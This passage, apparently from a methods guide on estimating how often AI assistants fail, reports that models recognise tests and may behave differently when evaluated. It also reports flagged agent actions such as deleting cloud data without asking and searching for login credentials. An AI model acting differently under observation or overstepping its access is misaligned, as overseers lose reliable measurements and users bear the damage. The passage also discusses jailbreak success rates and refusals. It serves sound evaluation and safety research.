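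Old traffic doesn't represent future use well when the product gains a new ability. If the next assistant can issue refunds itself, customers will ask it to, and they will dispute what it does. Last month's conversations contain hardly any such exchanges, so even a very large replay would miss them. The good results across GPT-5 releases come from models that did broadly similar things.

### Models that recognise a test

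Realistic inputs also help keep a model from recognising that it is being tested and behaving differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has become more of a problem as models have improved. If a model behaves better under test, the measured failure rate will be too low. The rate can also be too high, since a model may take less care when it detects that a scenario is artificial.

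To see how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to separate instances of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, depending on the kind of test, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the mislabelled real conversations came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework. The detector's reasoning mainly mentioned obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

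A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while working on it. The study therefore also searched the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for statements that they were being evaluated. In tests of whether a model would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In a March 2026 research post, OpenAI noted that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

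Replaying real tasks may not stop the newest models from noticing that they are being tested. When OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra on its own staff's coding tasks, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the comparison with it is only rough. To check whether awareness explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI dropped every task where either model had expressed suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test without writing it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw even more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, and expects later versions always to know when they are being tested.

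The airline should at least remove the obvious cues. A test in which every passenger is called Jane Smith and every booking reference is ABC123 is easy to spot. Replayed conversations avoid this if the anonymizing software replaces personal details with plausible fake ones.

### Agents and simulated tools

A replay is harder when the system uses tools. An agent that edits files or sends messages may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. Rebuilding that state exactly is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

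Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. The simulator could look up what the tools had returned in the original conversation, run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past tool calls and their results, and read from some network services without changing anything. A judge model then compared the real and simulated versions of each task and tried to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

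A simulation can fool a judge without reproducing the real failure rate, so the team also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 and found rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. They then compared the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol with later use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use later showed increases of similar size.

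For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Although Astra had fewer flagged runs overall, it searched for login credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI regards these figures as evidence about use inside the company rather than about safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

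The airline's tools are simpler, but the same problem arises. A customer who asked in March about an April flight has since taken it, so the booking system would now give the new model a different result from the one the old model received. The developers can store each lookup result with the conversation and return it when the new model makes the same lookup. If the new model looks up something else, a simulator can generate a plausible record. Refunds and rebookings should go to a dummy version of the tool that records the request without carrying it out.

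### Teams without past traffic

A company launching its first assistant has no user conversations to replay, and an outside auditor usually can't get them. Public chat data is one substitute. The best-known collection, *WildChat* (2024), contains a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Ai2, which hosts the data, says they used two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces and didn't need an account. Hugging Face is a site for people who build AI models, so these users were probably more technical than the general public. People with private questions also had good reason to go elsewhere, since their chats would be shared.

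Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations and used the results to forecast how often the models would misbehave in real use. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent traffic. The researchers correctly predicted from WildChat which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time.

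Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and examined where it fails. The chats date from April 2023 to May 2024. About 67% of the sampled chats have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work, as for the rest. Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

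An auditor can use WildChat to learn roughly which failures of a general chatbot are common and which are rare. But the auditor can't use it to estimate how often the airline's assistant gives wrong refund advice, because few WildChat users asked about fare rules and none of them were using that assistant.

The airline's own records are probably more useful, even if they come from human agents. In a shadow run, the new assistant receives a copy of each live question and writes a reply that no customer sees, while a human agent gives the real answer. The questions, help pages and bookings are all current, which keeps environment error low. The human agent introduces bias, because people write differently to a person than to a chatbot, and from the second message onwards they are responding to what the agent said. A shadow run is therefore most informative about opening questions.

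The outcomes in old records also need checking before testers treat them as correct answers. GitHub found that developers closed warnings about leaked passwords because the warning was wrong, they had already changed the password, they accepted the risk, or they just wanted to get on with their work. When an airline chat ends without a complaint, the customer may have got the right answer or may have given up.

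In a beta test, invited customers use the assistant before general release. Unlike the people in shadow runs and public chat data, they respond to the assistant's own replies. But volunteers tend to be curious and patient, so many will ask questions to see what the assistant can do, and few will have an urgent problem during the two-week test, such as being stranded at an airport with a sick child. The measured rate may be too low because urgent, complicated cases are missing, or too high because testers try to break the assistant. The airline can reduce this bias by inviting customers at random instead of asking for volunteers, although those who accept will still be self-selected. Failures also affect real customers, as they do in a staged rollout.

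Any team can write its own test scenarios, but they have the same bias as any hand-picked set, and they are the inputs a model is most likely to recognise as a test. They are useful for testing cases that are rare in real data. GitHub wrote examples with missing context and unusual formatting for this purpose, and recommends using such examples to supplement production-like data.

A team can correct part of the bias in all these sources if it knows the real mix of inputs in advance. The airline may not know how customers will phrase their questions to a chatbot, but its call centre can count how many calls are about refunds.

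### Sampling unevenly and correcting for it

Even a company with plenty of traffic may not want a purely random sample, because some kinds of conversation are rare and fail often. Suppose that 90% of the airline's conversations are routine and the assistant fails on 1% of them. The other 10% are refund disputes, and it fails on 12% of those. The true failure rate is

$$0.9\times 1\%+0.1\times 12\%=2.1\%.$$

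Disputes are a tenth of the traffic and produce more than half of the failures. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 100 disputes. The developers might therefore test 500 routine conversations and 500 disputes, but the raw failure rate would then be 6.5%, about three times the true rate. If they tested only routine conversations, they would report 1%, less than half the true rate.

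The half-and-half test is perfectly usable if the developers weight its results by the real traffic. This is stratified sampling: divide the traffic into groups, called strata, sample at random within each, and combine the results in proportion to each group's real share. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of traffic and has a measured failure rate $\hat p_h$, the overall estimate is

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h.$$

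Equivalently, each test conversation gets a weight equal to its group's share of traffic divided by the group's share of the test. Here a routine conversation counts $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ times and a dispute $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ times. The five expected failures among routine conversations then count as 9 and the 60 among disputes as 12, for a total of 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%. Weighting cannot correct the routine-only test, because it contains no disputes.

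The standard error of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary between repeated tests, is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}},$$

where $n_h$ is the number of tests in each stratum. For a fixed total, it is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. A group deserves more tests if it is large or if its failure rate is closer to one half. With the airline's numbers, the best split of 1,000 tests is about 734 routine conversations and 266 disputes.

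| 1,000 tests | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, dispute rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, about 900 routine and 100 disputes | 0.45 points | 3.2 points |
| 734 routine, 266 disputes, reweighted | 0.39 points | 2.0 points |
| 500 routine, 500 disputes, reweighted | 0.43 points | 1.5 points |

The overall estimate improves only a little, with the best split about as precise as 1,380 random tests. Most of the benefit is in the estimate of the dispute rate, which the airline needs if it is considering sending all disputes to human agents. The developers don't know the failure rates in advance, but a small pilot test gives good enough guesses. A poor guess makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The gain is larger when nearly all failures come from a small, identifiable part of the traffic, so Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for failures too rare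 for a plain replay to catch, such as those that occur in one in ten million conversations.

Reweighting corrects only the mix of strata. If the developers pick 500 disputes that happen to be simple, the rate measured on disputes will be too low, and the error will carry into the weighted total. The choice of strata matters too. The Facebook vaccine survey's weights ignored education. Similarly, the airline could weight its results by topic and still get the wrong total if the assistant fails more often with customers writing in their second language and the test includes too few of them. The airline also has to assign each conversation to a stratum by something it can see in live traffic, such as the topic of the customer's message, or it will have no traffic shares to use as weights.

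Those shares are estimates. If disputes could make up 8% to 12% of traffic, the overall rate could be between 1.9% and 2.3%, before accounting for sampling error. If the mix changes, the airline can update the forecast without running new tests. For example, if storms double disputes to 20% of conversations for a month, the same test results give $0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 12\%=3.2\%$, or 6,400 bad conversations instead of 4,200 if total traffic stays the same. This update assumes that disputes about cancelled flights are no harder than the ones in the test. If they are harder, the airline needs a sample of those as well.

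## How errors by the grader distort a failure rate

A representative sample still gives the wrong failure rate if the grader misjudges the replies. The airline can't pay people to read 200,000 conversations a month, so it will probably use a language model as the grader and have people check some of its verdicts. Pinterest has graded a daily sample of posts this way for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review.

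### Why false alarms swamp rare failures

A grader can miss a real failure or flag an acceptable reply. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity.

Suppose the assistant invents a fare rule in 0.1% of conversations, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Of 200,000 conversations, 200 contain a failure, and the grader flags 180 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 199,800, which adds 1,998 false alarms. The measured failure rate is 2,178 out of 200,000, or 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations contain a real failure.

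The grader's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The grader is right 99% of the time, but one that passed every response would be right 99.9% of the time, because only 0.1% of responses are failures. The measured failure rate also changes little when the true rate changes. If the true rate doubled, the measured rate would rise from 1.09% to 1.18%, and if the developers fixed every failure, it would still be 1%.

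For a true rate $\theta$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta).$$

When failures are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed failures do. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate makes about half of all detections false, whereas missing a tenth of the failures lowers the measured rate by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader's instructions to minimise false alarms while still catching enough violations. Staff don't trust a sudden rise in the measured rate until they have checked the posts behind it.

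A low measured rate is more informative because false alarms only add to the count, so the true rate cannot exceed $m/s$, sampling error aside. If a grader with 90% sensitivity flags 0.05% of conversations, the true rate is at most 0.056%. This bound is too low if the tester overestimates the grader's sensitivity. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, three of the four model graders missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. One of them, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its instructions contained no examples. Its safety filter also blocked the grading of many violating answers. If a tester drops ungraded answers like these from the count, the measured failure rate falls because some of the worst answers are left out.

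Grader error also means that an accurate forecast doesn't prove the measured failure rate is correct. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a forecast could exactly match the rate measured after release even if both were too high.

### Correcting the measured rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Solving the equation above for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

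$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

For the airline, this is $(0.01089 + 0.99 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 - 1) = 0.00089/0.89$, or 0.1%, as it should be.

The correction works here only because we know the specificity exactly. If the specificity were 99.2%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of 0.32%. If it were 98.9%, the corrected rate would be slightly negative, which is impossible. In practice the airline would estimate specificity by taking, say, 1,000 replies that people have judged acceptable and counting how many the grader flags. If it flags 10, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to 0.6%, which is up to about 1,200 failures a month.

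Uncertainty about a test's false-alarm rate has undermined a published result. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for test errors and for who took part, the researchers put the infection rate between 2.5% and 4.2%. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be negative, but 401 samples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to explain all 50 positives. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) allowed for this uncertainty and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate.

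*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction for model graders, with a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the human-labelled set and the test set. It also suggests labelling a small pilot set and using it to decide how many acceptable and unacceptable replies people should label next. For the airline, nearly all the labels should go to acceptable replies, because almost all the uncertainty comes from specificity.

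Even so, the correction is inefficient for failures this rare. To estimate the true rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 190,000 acceptable conversations, even with unlimited machine labels. Without the grader, they would need to label only about 15,000 randomly sampled conversations.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate. The airline's grader is far above that threshold, since nearly all of its measured rate consists of false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the acceptable limit instead of the result. If the airline will tolerate a true rate of 0.1%, the matching limit on the measured rate is $1\% + (90\% - 1\%)\times 0.1\% = 1.089\%$. Adjusting the limit suits a pass-or-fail test, but it depends on the same uncertain estimate of specificity.

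### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to measure how far the grader overcounts or undercounts, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity separately. Suppose the grader flags 5.5% of 200,000 conversations, and people label a further 1,000 drawn at random from the same traffic. In those 1,000, the grader flags 56 and people find 51 failures. The grader has overcounted by 0.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 5.5% − 0.5% = 5.0%. In symbols,

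$$\hat\theta = \hat m - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\hat y_j - y_j),$$

where $\hat m$ is the measured rate on the large set, $k$ is the number of human-labelled conversations, $\hat y_j$ is 1 if the grader flags conversation $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if a person finds a failure in it.

A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a factor $\lambda$. The estimate uses only the human labels if $\lambda = 0$ and matches the formula above if $\lambda = 1$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies those formulas to the airline's grader, with 1,000 random human labels and 200,000 machine labels.

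| Standard error, percentage points | True rate 5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| PPI++, best $\lambda$ | 0.36 | 0.10 |

When the true failure rate is 5%, combining the grader with 1,000 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 3,700 human labels alone would. When the rate is 0.1%, the grader adds almost no precision even with the best tuning, and the other two methods give worse estimates than the human labels alone. The standard error is as large as the rate in this case, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains only one failure on average.

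Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues object that this method becomes biased if the human-labelled conversations differ from the traffic, for example because the tester has added extra failures. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid then if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled conversations as on the traffic. So prediction-powered inference is the better choice when people label a random sample of the traffic, and Rogan–Gladen is better when they label a set with extra failures.

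For rare failures, the airline should have its reviewers read all 2,178 conversations that the grader flagged, which will reveal the 180 real failures among them. The reviewers can then read 3,000 random conversations from those that the grader passed. If these contain no failures, which is likely, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate among all the passed conversations is 0.1%, or about 200 missed failures. This takes roughly 5,200 human labels and puts the month's total between 180 and about 380. Pinterest similarly samples posts with high risk scores more often and then reweights the results. Reviewers also make mistakes, and one who wrongly failed 1% of the 3,000 would add 30 false failures. Pinterest checks its grader against the majority verdict of three reviewers.

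### Comparing systems and attacks

If a grader had the same sensitivity and specificity on every system, its errors would shrink the differences between systems' measured failure rates but leave their ranking unchanged. If sensitivity and specificity differ between systems, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the grader is right about 80% of the outputs from each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the grader has 76% sensitivity and 84% specificity on one system, and 90% and 70% on the other. A similar problem has occurred in practice with Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of answering safely that both a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader often mistook for compliance.

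Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which rules out comparing the best of 392 answers with a single answer. Each measurement must also be valid, which depends on the requests as well as the grader. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed the ten requests in the set's political category and found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A grader that detected compliance perfectly would still count answers to those two as successful attacks.

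Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 harmful requests and three graders. Translating the requests into another language ranked first among the attacks under the keyword rule, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last under the model grader, with 2.7%. Under a trained classifier, the rate was 62.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such answers as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help an attacker.

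The model grader did not always give the lowest rate. The layered science-fiction story scored 37.3% under the model grader and zero under the classifier. When Llama 2 answered each unchanged request 100 times, the rate was 50% under the model grader, 80% under the classifier and 100% under the keyword rule. The model grader had not been validated for this task, so its figures may be wrong too, but the translated-back answers are clear evidence against the keyword rule.

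A tester can correct for such differences only by measuring the grader's errors separately for each system. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined what happens when testers save work by measuring them once and reusing the result. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is zero for a grader that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any error in the calibration, and in one comparison, reusing the figures favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals.

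### Picking the worst of many outputs

If a jailbreak test counts a request as a success whenever the grader flags any of its answers, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of answers, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if the errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate over 50 answers would make 39.5% of requests look like successes even if no answer was harmful. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

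A grader's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a grader that misjudges one answer will probably misjudge others like it. This reduces how much the errors inflate the failure rate. But some attacks use a grader's scores to choose their next prompt, which can steer them towards harmless outputs that the grader wrongly marks as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked 6,642 outputs from attacks on four open models, all of which one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, human reviewers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement. On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than chance. Their accuracy on all outputs would be higher, because the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. But flagged outputs determine an attack success rate. In one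 comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Adding more graders may not help, because on some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

The airline's testers should therefore read the flagged answers before they count a request as jailbroken. They should collect several flagged answers per request, since the highest-scoring one may be a false alarm even when another is a real success.

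### Failures that the final answer does not show

A grader can also miss failures because it reads only part of what the assistant produces. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that it has emailed an itinerary, and the email includes another passenger's passport number. A grader that reads only the on-screen reply will miss the leak.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured leaks of private data in teams of AI agents built on older models such as GPT-4o. The final output contained a leak in 27.2% of 4,979 runs, but 68.9% of runs had a leak in the output, in messages between agents or in shared memory. Checking only the final output would therefore have wrongly passed 41.7% of all runs. Their strict definition of a leak includes private data that one agent passes to another unnecessarily, even if no outsider sees it. The airline might not count every such message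 as a failure, but it would if outside contractors could read the message logs.

Under that definition, even a perfect grader that reads only the final output has a sensitivity of about 39%. Human labels cannot reveal the problem if the reviewers also read only the final output. The grader and the reviewers both need the full record of the run, including what the agent sent through its tools. Baek and colleagues gave their grader this record.

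## Measuring hallucination

A reply from an airline's assistant may contain nine true statements and one false one. To measure hallucination, a tester splits each reply into claims, checks each one, and combines the verdicts into a rate per claim, per reply or per conversation. The tester's choices in these steps can change the rate severalfold.

### Splitting replies and checking claims

Suppose a customer asks about cancelling. The assistant apologises, then says that the fare includes one 23 kg bag, that the customer can cancel for a full refund within 24 hours of booking, and that cancelling later costs $50. The apology contains nothing to check, so the grader ignores it. The grader has to keep the 24-hour limit in the refund claim, because the claim would be false without it.

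The statement about the bag could count as one claim or two, since it gives both a number and a weight. If the real limit is 20 kg, one claim in three is false under the first rule and one in four under the second. Testers therefore need a written rule for splitting answers into claims, and they can't compare claim rates that come from different rules. Padding also lowers a claim rate. If the assistant adds four true claims about the airline's app, its error rate falls from one in four to one in eight, but the customer still gets the wrong weight limit.

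A claim should also keep its attribution. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested chatbots on journalistic document research. Most of the errors were unsupported interpretations rather than invented names or numbers. In one pattern, chatbots presented a senator's opinion about TikTok from a hearing as fact. A grader that reduces "the senator called the app dangerous" to "the app is dangerous" would make the same mistake.

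The grader then checks each claim against real-world facts, the supplied source, or both. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a language model with web access looks for factual errors. The airline's grader also needs the current tariff and the help pages that the assistant retrieved. The grader should record separately whether each claim is true and whether the pages support it. Claims that nobody can check need their own label, or graders will guess.

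Some false claims concern the input itself. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts that test for such claims. One set asks for work that requires tools the model doesn't have, and the other refers to missing material, such as an attachment. For example, an airline customer might write "see my boarding pass" when the upload has failed. If the assistant then describes the pass, a grader can tell that the description is made up only if it knows what the assistant received.

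### From claim rates to reply rates

If 2% of an assistant's claims are false and errors are independent, a reply with ten claims is free of errors with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. The same assistant can therefore be described as wrong 2% of the time, counting false claims, or about 18% of the time, counting replies with at least one false claim.

Errors are rarely independent. An assistant that misreads a fare type, for example, will probably also get the baggage allowance, the change fee and the refund wrong. If 1,000 replies contain ten claims each and 200 of those claims are false, the number of replies with an error could be anywhere from 20 to 200, depending on how the false claims cluster.

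| How the 200 false claims fall | Replies with an error |
|---|---|
| Each in a different reply | 20% |
| Independently | 18% |
| In groups of four | 5% |
| In groups of ten | 2% |

A simple identity links the two rates. If replies contain $m$ claims on average, a share $q$ of all claims is false, and a faulty reply contains $k$ false claims on average, then

$$\text{reply rate} = \frac{mq}{k}.$$

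The claim rate alone doesn't determine $k$, so testers should measure both rates directly. Hagar and colleagues found about 36 errors in 40 replies. If the errors had been scattered at random, about 60% of the replies would have contained at least one. Only 30% did, because the faulty replies averaged three errors each.

A reply-level error rate may also count only serious errors. In OpenAI's 2025 chart for ChatGPT traffic with browsing, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims are incorrect, and its replies contain 7.2 correct claims on average. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of replies would contain at least one false claim. OpenAI reports that 4.8% of replies contain at least one *major* incorrect claim. That figure is lower both because errors cluster in some replies and because it excludes minor errors, and the chart doesn't separate the two effects.

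The airline should mainly measure the share of conversations that contain a false claim, since one false refund rule can mislead a customer even if every other claim is true. The share of claims that are false is still useful for diagnosis. If the developers shorten replies and the conversation rate falls while the claim rate stays the same, the assistant is making fewer claims but is no more accurate.

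### Counting refusals separately

An assistant that declines every question never hallucinates, so testers need to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Here are two invented versions of the airline's assistant, each tested on 1,000 questions whose answers are in the help pages.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, share of questions | Wrong, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
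| Version A | 900 | 60 | 40 | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Version B | 500 | 40 | 460 | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Version B misleads fewer customers, but a larger share of its answers are wrong. Which version is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, version A scores $900 - 60\lambda$ and version B scores $500 - 40\lambda$. Version B scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 20, meaning that one wrong answer does more harm than 20 correct answers do good.

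Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory, than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score was slightly lower. It would have looked better or worse than Mythos 5 depending on whether a report included only correct answers or only errors.

Sometimes a refusal is the right answer. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. The models produced ungrounded code in 54% of cases, refused in 31%, and gave a sound answer without refusing in the other 15%, for instance by correcting a misspelled package name. To check for excessive caution, the researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests that differed only slightly from the impossible ones. Across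 1,547 responses to these, the models wrongly refused once. The airline could pair questions in the same way, asking about a fare that exists and one that doesn't.

Evaluators also need a rule for counting hedged answers. Dasu and colleagues counted a hallucination when a model warned that a package might not exist but wrote code for it anyway. Such cases make up about a fifth of their total, and counting them separately would lower the 54% to about 44%. Either rule is defensible, because a customer told that the fee is "probably $50" has had some warning but may well act on that figure.

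A model can also fail to answer. MiniMax-M3 used its whole output allowance on reasoning for 28 of 361 prompts and never replied. The researchers counted most of these cases as hallucinations, which raised the model's hallucination rate by about five percentage points. A customer who gets no reply is poorly served but hasn't been told anything false, so the airline should record these cases as a separate kind of failure.

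### Provoked errors and ordinary questions

The same 17 models hallucinated 5% of the time on the solvable requests and 54% of the time on the impossible ones. The difference comes from the inputs. The researchers wrote all the requests themselves, so neither figure is an estimate of how often programmers encounter hallucinations. The impossible requests were still somewhat useful for ranking models, because models that hallucinated more on them also tended to hallucinate more on the solvable ones (a correlation of 0.64).

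Some test makers select questions because models fail them. For *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), volunteers wrote Arabic questions about common false beliefs, obscure facts and matters with no answer. The researchers tried these on several models, kept the ones most likely to cause hallucinations, and later added some that no model had seen. The final 827 questions are useful for finding weaknesses in Arabic, but a model's failure rate on them depends partly on how strictly the researchers selected them. Human graders also marked partial hallucinations, in which a reply answers the main question correctly but adds an invented fact that a check of the main answer alone would miss.

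Samples of ordinary questions are rarer because people have to check open-ended replies by hand. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built one called AuthenHallu from a public collection of a million chats. They found hallucinations in 251 of 800 replies (31.4%) and in 163 of 400 conversations (40.8%). Each conversation has two replies, so if errors occurred independently, 53% of conversations would contain at least one. Because errors cluster within conversations, the margin of error on the 31.4% is about four percentage points either way, somewhat wider than it would be for 800 independent replies.

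The chats date from April to August 2023 and come from 25 models of that time, so the 31.4% is weak evidence about current products. The sample is also narrower than its source. The researchers kept English chats with exactly two questions, removed unsafe ones, left out groups of chats that mainly asked for stories or code, and then chose the most typical chats on each remaining topic. Unusual questions, which may be harder, were therefore less likely to be included.

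The definition is also broad. When a user asked how to make amphetamines and the chatbot described the drug instead, the reply counted as a hallucination, though many developers would call it a safe refusal. It is one of 85 replies that conflict with the user's request, and without them the rate would be 20.8%. Three trained annotators judged the first 200 conversations and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One person judged the other 200.

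Ren and colleagues also tried six open models as graders, without access to outside sources. The best, Qwen-3-32B, would have produced a hallucination rate of 32.0%, which is almost exactly right, but only because its 89 missed hallucinations and 94 false alarms nearly cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel if hallucinations were rarer, because this grader wrongly flags about one in six acceptable replies.

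### Forty replies about TikTok

In July and August 2025, Hagar and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. They collected 300 news articles, court papers and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They wrote five queries, from a broad request for the main arguments to detailed questions about particular cases, and ran each with 10, 100 or 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it produced 10 replies, while the other tools produced 15 each.

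Twelve of the 40 replies (30%) contained a hallucination. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate on queries like these is 18% to 45%.

The comparison between tools is even weaker. NotebookLM hallucinated in 2 of 15 replies (13%, interval 4% to 38%), while ChatGPT and Gemini each hallucinated in 40% of theirs (combined interval 23% to 59%). If all three tools were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time. That calculation treats the replies as independent, although each tool answered the same five queries two or three times. If the true rates were 13% and 40%, the researchers would have needed about 42 independent replies from each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

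Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional and accept that the sample can't establish precise rates. They still conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, but 40 replies are too few to show this. The study is better evidence about the kinds of error tools make. It found that they may state an opinion as fact or invent a document's intended audience, and a newsroom can check for both without knowing how common they are.

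### Sensitivity to wording

A model's average accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 older open models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent versions. On Med-HALT, a medical test, they shuffled the answer options. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across shuffles, but its answer changed at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31%.

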